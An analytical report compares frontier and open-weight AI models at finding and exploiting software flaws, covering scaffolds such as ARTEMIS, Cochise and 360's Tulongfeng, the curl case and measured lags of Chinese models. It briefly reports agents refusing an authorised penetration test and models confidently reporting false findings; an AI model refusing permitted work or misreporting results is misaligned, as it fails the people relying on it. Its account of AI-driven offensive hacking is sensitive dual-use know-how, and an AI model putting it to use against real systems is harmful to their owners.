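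The table varies this invented example.

| Flaws caught | Sound functions wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 10% | 10 | 999 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1% | 9 | About 100 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | About 10 | 47% |

Catching every flaw adds only one true alarm. Reducing the rate of false alarms helps far more, but even a detector that wrongly flags only one in a thousand functions without flaws will produce slightly more false alarms than true ones. AISLE's results on repaired code therefore matter more than its perfect score on the original FreeBSD flaw.

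A security researcher who writes as clearbluejar ran into the same problem with AISLE's scanner. In *System Over Model, Tested*, he reports running it with two open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the known flaw. Gemma 4 31B produced 30 findings that survived review. He checked all 30 against the code and judged only one to be a real defect, which was not the known flaw.

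Gemma had missed the flaw through bad luck. When the researcher ran it on that file again, it found the flaw 17 times out of 17. Repeated runs did not fix the false alarms, so he added a step in which the same model had to trace whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. This cut the 30 findings to 5. In a separate check, the new step kept the known FreeBSD flaw every time. The researcher teaches a course on building such systems, but he has published his code and results for others to check.

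#### How an exploit sorts true alarms from false ones

A model's review of its own findings is only as reliable as its judgement. A working exploit is stronger proof that a flaw is real, and Semgrep argues in *Mythos* that such exploits let users ignore hallucinated findings.

In the invented example, suppose the model can build working exploits for six of the nine flaws it caught. None of the 999 false alarms leads to a working exploit, so the reviewer can start with six confirmed flaws rather than sort through all 1,008 alarms. But three real flaws remain among the unproven alarms, and a defender who discarded every alarm without an exploit would leave them unrepaired.

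For memory errors, an input that crashes the program is usually enough to prove that something is wrong, so a full exploit often isn't necessary. Many models can produce such an input. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence that running the program helps. It tested whether models could construct inputs that reach particular points deep inside real programs. With feedback on how close each attempt came, the average success rate rose from 19.3 to 36.4 per cent.

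Mythos Preview's skill with exploits still gives a better idea of how serious a flaw is than a crash can. Epoch AI notes that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks saw the model combine minor flaws into serious attacks, which helped them decide what to repair first. Looking for crashes also misses flaws that never cause one, such as a bug that makes a website show a customer someone else's records.

### Evidence from real software

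The largest body of evidence comes from organisations that used Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities that 21 of them disclosed. The total was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May.

Spending on the search rose at the same time. Anthropic's credits alone, worth up to $100 million, would pay for about 5,000 searches like the one it ran on OpenBSD. An older model with the same budget might also have found many of these flaws, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the model. Finding out would require testing an older model and Mythos Preview on the same code with equal budgets.

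Results from individual users conflict. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Firefox fixed 423 security flaws in April, 271 of which Mythos Preview had found. An older model, Opus 4.6, had searched Firefox before Mythos Preview did. The same review cites XBOW, a security company, which found Mythos Preview substantially better than GPT-5.5 at finding website flaws from source code alone.

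Semgrep got a very different result for a type of flaw that lets a user see another person's data by changing an ID number. In *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, Mythos Preview ranked 15th of 17 configurations by the share of known flaws it found. An open-weight model that cost $4.29 per run did better. Semgrep graded Mythos Preview by a different method and ran it in a product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once, so the exact ranking is unreliable. The result still fits Fort's view that the best model depends on the task.

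#### The curl case

Sceptics most often cite the case of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes what happened in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned the code for him and sent a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team judged three to be false positives and one an ordinary bug. The fifth was a real but low-severity vulnerability.

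Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". He also praised the report, which described about twenty bugs with barely any false positives. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so most of the easy bugs were gone. On this evidence alone, the disappointing result could mean either that Mythos Preview was no better than earlier tools or that curl had few flaws left to find.

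Later discoveries count against the second explanation. *AISLE Discovers 6 New CVEs in curl, Including the Oldest Issue Ever Reported* (AISLE, 2026) reports that curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, six of which AISLE had found after the Mythos Preview scan. One had been in the code since 2001, so the scan must have missed it. In August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more. AISLE then submitted 29 reports. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that six of them became official vulnerabilities, all of low severity.

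Both comparisons favour AISLE's system on this program, but the conditions were unequal because AISLE searched after Mythos Preview and could find only what Mythos Preview had missed. A fair comparison would require running both on the same version of the code and counting what each found that the other didn't. AISLE also has not published what its searches of curl cost.

#### AISLE's record

AISLE lists 261 confirmed vulnerabilities in 67 projects, 115 of them high-severity or critical. By April 2026 it had found 15 in OpenSSL, which protects much of the internet's traffic, including all 12 that OpenSSL disclosed in one release. The software's maintainers accepted these findings, which makes them much better evidence than a company's private benchmark. The figures also helped AISLE sell a product, and the Canadian AI company Cohere acquired AISLE in November 2026.

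AISLE's record is strong evidence that a well-designed system can find serious flaws without Mythos Preview. It is much weaker evidence about what small models can find, because Fort says that AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's, and AISLE does not say which models found which flaws. AISLE has not shown that small models found all the vulnerabilities on its confirmed list, though a reader could easily conclude this by combining the list with its test of small models.

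### Discovery

Small models can find some of the same flaws as Mythos Preview. The clearest example is the FreeBSD flaw, which cheap open-weight models found in a full-length file once AISLE's scanner organised the work. A follower can find simple memory errors like this one without a frontier model if it has a good scaffold and people who can sort the results.

The evidence that small models can find subtle flaws is weaker. One small model explained the OpenBSD flaw when AISLE gave it the right function and a hint, but no published test shows a small model finding it in the whole codebase. Larger models that are still behind the frontier have done better without such help. Shi, Lin and colleagues ran five Chinese models for 12 hours on each of 11 widely used programs, after conventional automated testing had already covered the easy parts. The researchers confirmed 13 distinct bugs that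 the models found, although not every bug is a security flaw and none of these models is small.

Mythos Preview's clearest advantage in discovery is that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better, which saves reviewers time. This matters more to organisations with few skilled reviewers. A large security company can examine hundreds of doubtful reports, but for the volunteers who maintain a small open-source project, many false alarms may be worse than no scan.

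### Exploitation

AISLE's test provides no comparable evidence for exploit development, because no model had to build a working attack. Fort gave the models details of FreeBSD's defences and asked how someone might exploit the flaw, and they gave plausible answers. When he added that the full attack was too large for the available space, none proposed the solution that Mythos Preview had used. Several suggested other approaches, but AISLE did not test them. Fort thinks Mythos Preview outperforms the other models at this kind of inventive step.

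Exploiting the FreeBSD flaw did not require Mythos Preview. According to a timeline by the security blog flyingpenguin, researchers used Opus 4.6 to build two working exploits in about four hours, after the flaw had become public. But Opus 4.6 had itself been a frontier model only weeks earlier, and the gap between models is much wider on harder targets. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that Mythos Preview achieved full control on 16 to 18 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5.

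No published result shows a small model doing anything similar. Microsoft's small security model scored zero on ExploitGym, although refusals may have contributed. Fort argues that this matters little to defenders, who can repair a flaw without exploiting it. An attacker who finds a flaw with a small model will usually still need a stronger model or a skilled person to turn it into a working attack.

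## Organising agents around a weaker model

AISLE's scanner helped cheap models find a flaw in a full-length file. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360 Security Technology, goes much further, claiming that organised agents can bring weaker Chinese models up to the level of Mythos Preview. Whether that is plausible depends on why the weaker model fails, because a scaffold can correct only some weaknesses.

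### What the parts of an agent system do

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes four steps shared by most agent systems for finding flaws. The agents survey the target to learn where outside data enters and how the components fit together. They narrow the search to the riskiest parts, form a hypothesis about a specific flaw, and test it, for example by running an input against the program. One model could do all of this in a single long session, but weaker models tend to lose track of the task in long sessions.

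A separate planner helps a model keep to its goal. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes a small experimental system for attacking test networks. Its planner keeps a written tree of tasks, chooses the next one and passes it to an executor. The executor runs commands, reads the output, corrects its mistakes and returns a summary, so the planner doesn't have to read the raw output of every command. But the planner relies on the model's judgement, so a model that can't tell a promising lead from a dead end will still choose the wrong tasks.

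Cochise discards each executor when its task ends and starts the next with no memory of it. This keeps costs down and stops one executor's errors from spreading to the next. Findings and stolen accounts go into a separate store that the planner consults. The weak point is the executor's summary. If it leaves out an odd error message that later turns out to matter, no other agent will have access to it.

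Dividing the work among agents helps when a model overlooks flaws it wasn't asked to look for. *VulAgent* (2025) sends each piece of code to several agents, each looking for one class of flaw, and combines their reports into hypotheses to check. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a planner that creates agents for particular classes of flaw and did better than single agents. However, agents running on the same model share its blind spots. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, therefore recommends using one model to find flaws and a different one to check them.

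Tools give a model abilities it lacks. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) tested agents on commercial programs without their source code. General coding agents came close to a specialised system at finding flaws, but struggled to prove them in a debugger, a program for watching other software run. With the researchers' own tools for exploring and debugging programs, the general agents became competitive at proving flaws too. The project reported 39 previously unknown flaws to Microsoft and earned $203,000 in rewards.

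A database of past flaws helps mainly by telling a model where to look. The system in *Ulysses* (2026) built working exploits for 4 of 25 web applications when it had to locate the flaw itself, and for 10 when the researchers supplied the location. Even with the exact location, it failed on 15 applications, and flaws that lay behind a login or took several steps to exploit remained difficult. A database can't list a flaw that nobody has found, although it can point to code that resembles earlier mistakes.

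#### Checking each step

Verification offsets a model's tendency to treat its own mistakes as correct, and can make a large difference in a long attack. *Ulysses* counts an exploit only if the software detects its effect on the target, whatever the model reports.

If an attack takes twenty steps and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it will complete about 12 per cent of its attacks (0.9²⁰). If a check catches every failed step and allows one retry with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time (1 − 0.1²) and the whole attack succeeds 82 per cent of the time. If the check catches only half of the failures, the attack succeeds 32 per cent of the time.

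This works only if a failed step does no lasting damage and the model can sometimes do every step. If the model can never do one of the twenty steps, it will never complete an attack, however good the checks are. A scaffold is therefore much better at making a model reliable than at supplying a missing skill. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) suggests that in May 2026 open-weight models still lacked some of the skill needed for long searches. Although they all worked as agents, they confirmed so few flaws that the paper left them out of its comparison of effort between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6.

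### ARTEMIS on a live network

The best evidence on how much a scaffold matters comes from a test on a real network. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for flaws in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. One of the agents was ARTEMIS, a scaffold the researchers built for the study.

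ARTEMIS has a supervisor that keeps a task list and notes. When a scan turns up something interesting, the supervisor starts a sub-agent to investigate it. Another module writes the sub-agent's instructions for that task. As many as eight sub-agents worked at once. A final module tries to reproduce each finding and discards duplicates and false alarms. To run for hours, ARTEMIS summarises its progress, clears the model's working text and resumes from the summary.

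The researchers scored each valid finding for technical difficulty and severity, and gave less credit for identifying a flaw without exploiting it. They ran two versions of ARTEMIS. One used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents and a mixture of five models as the supervisor.

| Participant | Valid findings (of those submitted) | Score | Rank of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
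| Best professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 | 11 |
| CyAgent (a simpler research agent), Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 | 14 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 | 15 |

The mixed version beat nine of the ten professionals. The three GPT-5 results show the scaffold's effect most clearly because the model was the same each time. GPT-5 scored almost three times as high in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent, moving from last place to the middle of the human rankings.

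Much of that difference probably comes from how long each system kept working. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours, while the researchers scored ARTEMIS on ten hours of work. Keeping a model working is one of a scaffold's functions, but it also means that ARTEMIS used far more inference compute. A fairer test of how ARTEMIS organises its agents would restart Codex until it had used the same number of tokens.

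Refusals affected the comparison too. Claude Code and another agent, MAPTA, refused the task and found nothing, whereas ARTEMIS met no refusals with the same underlying models. A badly designed scaffold can also be worse than a simple one. Incalmo, another agent, got stuck in its initial survey of the network because its sequence of tasks was too rigid.

By contrast, GPT-5 solved 48.6 per cent of Cybench's short hacking challenges in ARTEMIS and 45.9 per cent in CyAgent. These percentages correspond to 18 and 17 of 37 tasks, a difference of one, which Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They say that ARTEMIS improves planning and execution in a complex setting but adds nothing to a model's knowledge of security, so they didn't expect it to help on small, self-contained tasks.

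#### What ARTEMIS missed

The researchers also examined four flaws that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had not. They gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying detail about each one, and it found all four at least once. This suggests that the agent could exploit the flaws but hadn't recognised where to look, the same difficulty that held back the system in *Ulysses*.

One of ARTEMIS's misses happened because it lacked a tool for using graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a graphical remote-control page. ARTEMIS worked from a command line and struggled with the page, so it reported some minor configuration errors and moved on. The professionals gave up on an old server because modern browsers refused to load its page over outdated encryption, but the command line helped ARTEMIS break in.

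ARTEMIS's checks also failed to catch five false findings from the GPT-5 version. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that a default password had worked because the server returned a success code, but the server had sent it back to the login page. A second agent relying on the same code would have confirmed the mistake.

#### What it cost

The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour to run. The mixed version, which placed second, cost $59 an hour, compared with a typical $60 for a professional. If spending was even over time, each valid finding cost about $30 with GPT-5 and $66 with the mixed models. The mixed version's findings were also harder and more serious on average.

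These results are limited because each version ran once and Lin and colleagues had too few participants for statistical tests. The university's IT staff knew about the exercise and let through actions they would normally have blocked, so the study doesn't show whether ARTEMIS could have stayed hidden. The models date from 2025. The finding most likely to last is that the same model can look weak or strong on a real network depending on the software around it.

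### Why stronger models need less scaffolding

Scaffolds seem to matter less as models improve. Happe and Cito report that research on automated attacks moved from complicated scaffolds to simpler ones as models got better. Their system, Cochise, has 630 lines of code, while the core code of three similar systems ranges from about 1,800 to 9,100 lines.

Cochise was tested on a practice network of Windows servers divided into three domains, each with its own administrators. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 each took over at least one domain in all five runs, and all three domains in three of them.

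| Model | Accounts captured per hour | Cost per hour | Cost per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8 | $1.75 | $0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.8 | $21.35 | $0.74 |

With the same scaffold, the two models differed clearly in speed, but the cheaper one got just as far at a fraction of the price. The network was easy, though, with no active defenders, and Happe and Cito compare it to that of a badly maintained small business. On a harder network, the cheaper model might not have got nearly as far as the other.

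Frontier models need less scaffolding because they already do much of what it adds. A model that can keep its own task list and notice its own errors gains little from a separate planner or reviewer. Happe and Cito expect the need for scaffolding to keep shrinking, but it hasn't disappeared. In their trial runs, a model using a minimal software-engineering scaffold gained an initial foothold in the practice network but didn't get through the later stages.

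*When Mythos Owns The Loop* (2026), from the security company Netskope, describes a similar change. Netskope's researchers had used GPT-5.5 inside a scaffold they controlled, but they let Mythos Preview decide what to examine, prove each flaw on a real system and have a second copy of itself verify the proof. The targets and tasks differed, so the comparison doesn't measure how much scaffolding either model needed, but it shows how much of the organising a strong model can take over.

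Happe and Cito did not test small models, but they cite earlier work in which a more structured scaffold improved smaller models' performance on networks of several machines. This makes sense, because a small model has more weaknesses that a scaffold can correct than a large one does. It also means that a follower's investment in scaffolding loses some of its value each time the follower gets a better model.

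### When the scaffold does the model's work

With a very small model, the scaffold can produce nearly all of the results attributed to the model. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, less than a two-thousandth the size of Kimi K3. They wrote a C program of about 550 lines and planted nine flaws in it, each of a different type.

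Their full system found all nine in about four minutes on a laptop. Groups of agents read the source code with help from software that searches for suspicious patterns. The system then ran the program on inputs the researchers had written by hand and on variations the model generated. A standard tool detected any memory errors.

The researchers next removed the pattern search, the handwritten inputs and a component that tidied up the model's labels. The same model now pointed to two of the nine faulty lines and correctly named the type of only one. None of the inputs it wrote triggered a planted flaw. Some contained placeholder text or unfinished commands.

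| Set-up | Flaws found (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 9 |
| Model without the handmade parts, judged by the lines it cited | 2 |
| Model without the handmade parts, judged by crashes | 0 |

In the full system, the pattern search and handwritten inputs found seven of the nine flaws. Another part of the system also found the one flaw credited to the model's own reading of the code. The perfect score therefore doesn't show that a tiny model can find all nine kinds of flaw, because conventional software found most of them.

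Riegler and colleagues had refined the system on these same nine flaws, so its perfect score doesn't indicate how it would do on other programs. They also didn't vary the model's size, and they don't claim that scaffolds matter more than models. Their experiment does show that removing the other parts and testing again can reveal what a model contributes. Replacing the model with a weaker one while keeping everything else would be just as informative. If the score barely fell, the scaffold would account for most of the performance.

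Knowing which part of a system produced its results matters a great deal for predicting what the system can do next, though an attacker or defender may care only that it works. Pattern searches and handwritten inputs find the kinds of flaw that their authors already understood, so a system that depends on them will miss unfamiliar ones.

### Tenzai's win with open-weight models

A contest on live targets offers better evidence that a scaffold can make an open-weight model competitive. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai won a three-month HackerOne contest over the summer using open-weight models from Z.ai. Organisations use HackerOne to pay outsiders to find flaws in their systems, and the contest's targets included the networks of government agencies, banks, hotels and airlines.

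The win shows that a skilled company can do valuable work on real systems without a closed American model. It also suggests that Z.ai's models were not a serious handicap for this kind of work. Because the targets are systems that organisations actually run, the result is stronger evidence than a score on a developer's own test.

But a ranking measures total output, which depends on effort as well as skill. A team that finds a flaw in 2 per cent of 5,000 targets will beat one that finds a flaw in 4 per cent of 1,000, by 100 flaws to 40, even though its system succeeds half as often. The result also depends on who entered, how much they spent and how the contest weighted serious flaws against minor ones.

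A ranking also does not separate the model's contribution from that of the scaffold or the staff. Tenzai had already announced that its system ranked in the top 1 per cent on six hacking-competition platforms, so the company was experienced at building agents. An earlier success on HackerOne also suggests that the scaffold matters. XBOW's system reached the top of the platform's American leaderboard with 285 reports, and NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reports that Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW, credited conventional software that checks each finding. He advised his audience not to trust a language model's claim that a flaw exists.

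Z.ai's models are also among the best that anyone can download. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though still behind the American frontier. Tenzai's result is therefore evidence of what experts can do with a strong model from behind the frontier, and it can't be generalised to small models. To measure how the choice of model affected the result, Tenzai could run the same scaffold with a leading closed model on the same targets and with the same budget.

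### 360's Tulongfeng

360 makes the most ambitious claim for agents. On 24 June 2026 it announced Tulongfeng, a system for finding flaws, and Yitianzhen, a defensive system. Zhou explained the reasoning in a speech at a Beijing conference, and 360 published the transcript.

#### Zhou's argument

Zhou accepted that Chinese models were 20 to 30 per cent behind in base capability, and proposed using a "professional attack-and-defence team" of agents instead of a "genius hacker". The Straits Times quotes him as saying the American approach relies on "the strongest model, the strongest computing power and the strongest chips". He compared Mythos to a top-end chip and his own system to a complete machine that runs around the clock and makes fewer mistakes.

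Zhou also had a strategic reason. Shen (2026) reports in *Mutually assured disruption?* that Zhou complained that American organisations could use Mythos to search Chinese systems for flaws while China was shut out of Project Glasswing. He wanted a Chinese equivalent as a deterrent.

Organising agents around a weaker model can improve its performance. ARTEMIS raised GPT-5 from last place to seventh, and a professional team does outperform a brilliant individual at some kinds of work. But a team can't complete a task that needs an insight none of its members can have. Agents that all run on the same model are more like copies of one person than a team of different experts, though 360 can partly avoid this problem by giving its agents different tools and knowledge.

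Zhou's figure of a 20 to 30 per cent gap is harder to use because it has no clear meaning without a test to measure it on. *让Agent挖漏洞*, an article by 李 (2026) for the Chinese site DoNews, describes an interview session in which Zhou said that an 80-point model could perform at 90 with a good scaffold. If Mythos Preview scores 100 on the same scale, the scaffold closes only half of a 20 per cent gap. He may not have meant the figures so precisely, but they don't support treating a weaker model with a good scaffold as equal to Mythos Preview.

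#### How Tulongfeng works

According to CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026), the agents begin by working out who might attack a target and which parts are most exposed. They follow data from file to file to find where it could do harm. The system then builds an isolated copy of the target, writes code to attack the suspected flaw and tests it. After each job, the agents review their work to improve later searches.

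This design uses every part described above, most importantly the testing of each flaw with a real attack. 李 writes that the method yields fewer findings than an indiscriminate search, but that 360 considers every one confirmed. The company also draws on 20 years of security work, including 38 billion attack samples and records of 250,000 vulnerabilities it has reported to regulators. It used some of this material to train specialised models and turned some into instructions for agents.

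Tulongfeng therefore combines agents, specialised training and private data. Even if it matched Mythos Preview, that wouldn't show that organisation alone can make up for a weaker model. Another country could copy the scaffold much more easily than the 20 years of records.

#### The 3,432 vulnerabilities

360 says Tulongfeng has found 3,432 vulnerabilities, of which Chinese authorities have confirmed 105, or 3 per cent. CBINEWS reports that the authorities confirmed all 105 as high-risk. But 李 and 雷峰网's *360发布“中国版Mythos”图龙锋*, published on the day of the launch, report that only several received that rating.

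The other 3,327 flaws are unconfirmed but may still be real. Confirmation takes time, and the authorities may not have examined most of them. The makers of the affected software may also have asked for secrecy while they prepare fixes, as happened with nearly all the flaws in Z.ai's public register. On the published figures, anywhere from 3 to 100 per cent of the reported flaws could be real.

Having independent experts check a small random sample of the unconfirmed reports would narrow this range. If they checked 100 and found 90 to be real, the true share among all the unconfirmed reports would probably lie between 83 and 94 per cent. The sample has to be random because 360 presumably sent its strongest findings to the authorities first.

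Three of the findings should be easier to check. Zhou says that Tulongfeng found a five-year-old flaw in the core of Windows, an eight-year-old one in Office and a ten-year-old one in Excel, and that Microsoft acknowledged all three. Neither CBINEWS nor 李 gives the identification numbers needed to look them up. Confirmation would be good evidence that the system, or the people using it, can find old flaws in software that many others have searched, but it wouldn't show how much the people helped.

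The total is weak evidence of quality. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 360 was already claiming about 1,000 vulnerabilities found with AI, some of them at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. The count had more than tripled by late June. The increase could reflect a better system, more computation or a looser definition of a vulnerability.

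#### Testing "Mythos-equivalent"

According to 李, Zhou considers the two systems equal because Tulongfeng can find the three main classes of flaw. A scanner that found one easy flaw of each class would also meet that standard. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* noted in June that no independent tests or benchmarks were available to check his claims. In August, Baptista and Chen of Reuters still described the claim as lacking independent verification.

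Limited access is a large part of the problem, because few outsiders could test both 360's system and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. 360 offered its system first to selected Chinese companies, including makers of chips and operating systems. Gartner's *360公司推出针对Claude Mythos的回应性产品* (Chen, Zhao and Yu, 2026) describes the system as open only to domestic partners in the company's alliance. Anthropic also restricts access to Mythos Preview.

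A convincing test would cover all three stages of an attack.

| Stage | Suitable test | Mythos Preview's result |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Both systems search the same large programs, which contain flaws unknown to either developer | Would have to be measured |
| Exploit development | ExploitGym, with the same time limit and defences | 157 of 898 through the intended flaw |
| Network operations | "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million tokens per run | 6 complete attacks in 10 |

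For the discovery test, experts who don't know which system wrote a report should judge whether it is correct and how serious the flaw is. They should also count false alarms and record the hours people spend on each system, since Tulongfeng's score might be due to the work of 360's staff. The flaws must be missing from 360's databases, or Tulongfeng could look them up. Both systems should have the same budget, which would probably allow Tulongfeng many more attempts if its models are cheaper.

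Ten runs on a network would be too few to show equal performance. If Tulongfeng also completed six out of ten, its true success rate could still be anywhere from about 31 to 83 per cent. The testers should decide in advance how large a difference they would still count as equal, then run enough attempts to detect a larger one.

360 could provide some of this evidence without giving anyone access to its system. It could run Tulongfeng on the public tests of exploit development and publish the exploits for others to try, since a working exploit is hard to fake. This would not show how many attempts it took or how much people helped, but a score near Mythos Preview's would make the claim far more credible than reporting more vulnerabilities would.

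### The same scaffold around a stronger model

Even if all of 360's claims are true, a leader can put an equally good scaffold around a better model. Anthropic's own results did not depend on an elaborate one. *You Don't Need Mythos*, a paper by the security company Xint, calls Anthropic's scaffold "genuinely simple", but notes that the operation around it was not. Anthropic's customers can add much more. Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview inside its own scaffold, which it had deliberately set to over-report, and says the model's findings were clearer than those of earlier models and more of them came with proof.

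Scaffolds also spread easily, because they are ordinary software and some developers publish their code. Lin and colleagues released ARTEMIS, and ndurner, a blogger who follows such tools, notes that in July 2026 the payments company Visa released its own system for finding and repairing flaws. Leaders and followers can both use these tools. Models may soon do some of the design work too. *MetaVul* (2026) describes agents that write scaffolds, test them and keep the best, so a developer with stronger models and more computation might also build better scaffolds.

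Giving two models the same scaffold could narrow the gap between them or widen it. It should narrow the gap when the weaker model's main problem is disorganisation, since the stronger model has less to gain from help with planning. The ARTEMIS results are weak evidence that the gap can widen. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 scored within about four points of each other in the simple CyAgent scaffold, while the two versions of ARTEMIS were 42 points apart. A good scaffold may give a better model more chances to use its knowledge. But the mixed version of ARTEMIS also used five different models as supervisor, so this is not a clean comparison of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

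A follower keeps an advantage only in what the leader can't easily copy, such as 360's private records of attacks, and even there American developers can find similar material among their partners, several of which are large security companies. But a follower can be dangerous without matching the leader. When Happe and Cito tested models on a badly maintained network, the cheaper model took full control as often as the stronger one, so an attacker with such a target would have had little reason to pay for the better model.

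## How far behind the followers are

Few outsiders can test 360's system, but anyone with enough chips can download the best Chinese open-weight models and test them against American ones. Estimates of the gap differ, even for a single model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI estimated GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, was around four months behind leading American systems. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis by Barry, puts the same model 6 to 7 months behind. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview and found almost no difference on one test of exploit development. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that models with this skill from developers other than Anthropic "have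 now arrived".

### How testers compute a lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to find an earlier closed model that performs about as well as the follower and count the months between their releases. On AISI's narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. Those two models came out in February 2026 and GLM-5.2 in June, so the lag was four months.

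Matching requires both models to take the same test. To compare models that took different ones, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, much as Epoch AI's index does. In CAISI's version, which comes from the study of human exams, a model's probability of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(δ − θ)).

CAISI plots ability on a scale where a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Gaining 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, which would raise an even chance to about 91 per cent. On this scale, too, GLM-5.2 is about level with Opus 4.6. CAISI also fits a straight line to each country's record-setting models since OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model to reason at length before answering.

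The calculation treats cyber skill as a single quantity, so the result depends on which tests it includes. NIST notes that Kimi K3's position on the scale is based only on ExploitBench, which gives it a wider margin of error than other models.

#### What a lag hides

A follower's lag in time and its gap in score can change separately because the frontier advances in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 from January to May, and a new one scores 80 in June. A follower that scores 50 in May is four months behind but has the same score as the leader. If it still scores 50 in June, it is five months behind and 30 points short.

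On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the frontier since January 2026. They trailed by about as many points on average as separate GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart.

Measuring the lag by release dates adds some error. The Straits Times reports that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety testing, and noze's *GLM-5.3* says that the weights were still unavailable four days after the announcement. Two weeks is an eighth of a four-month lag. The companies also had their models for some time before announcing them, and outsiders don't know how long.

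A measured lag shows how long followers took to catch up in the past. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of a score that OpenAI's o1-preview reached in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 reached 4.3 months later, and discusses which of the two dates to assign the gap to, a choice that matters when the frontier is speeding up. AISI's July 2026 estimate shows how soon followers matched the closed models of the previous winter. AISI warns that the estimate does not predict whether they will repeat the larger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

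According to the same analysis, this method overstates the lag if testers run more closed models than open ones. The first model to reach a given score has often had a lucky result, and testing more closed models gives them more chances at an early one.

### The measurements of 2026

The table gives the main comparisons published since July 2026. Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports figures from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports figures from A Security, an Israeli security company.

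| Date | Evaluator | Models | Test and budget | Result for the follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro; earlier closed models | 70 narrow tasks, five attempts each, 2.5 million tokens per attempt | 4 months behind (GLM), 5 months (DeepSeek) |
| July | AISI | The same | "The Last Ones", ten runs of up to 100 million tokens | Just under 7 months behind (GLM), more than 7 (DeepSeek) |
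| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2; Mythos Preview | ExploitBench, 300 messages per task | 21.4% against 57.2% |
| July | AISI and CAISI, published by NIST | Kimi K3; strongest American models | ExploitBench | 32% overall; code execution on 0 of 41 flaws, against an average of 20 |
| July | AISI and CAISI, published by NIST | The same | "The Last Ones", ten runs of up to 100 million tokens | Step 17 on average, against 28.5 |
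| September | CAISI, reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3; leading American systems | CAISI's cyber evaluation | About 4 months behind |
| September | Anthropic, reported by Kumari | GLM-5.3; Mythos Preview | ExploitBench, 410 attempts | 50 working exploits against 56 |
| October | Irregular, reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3; GPT-6 Astra | Multi-stage attack scenarios, different sets | 3 of 13 against 9 of 10 |
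| November | Barry, for Epoch AI | GLM-5.3; closed frontier | Cyber-ECI | 6 to 7 months behind |
| November | Vals AI, reported by Mediafax | DeepSeek; GPT-6 Sol Daybreak | Two simulated company networks | 73% of goals against 81% |
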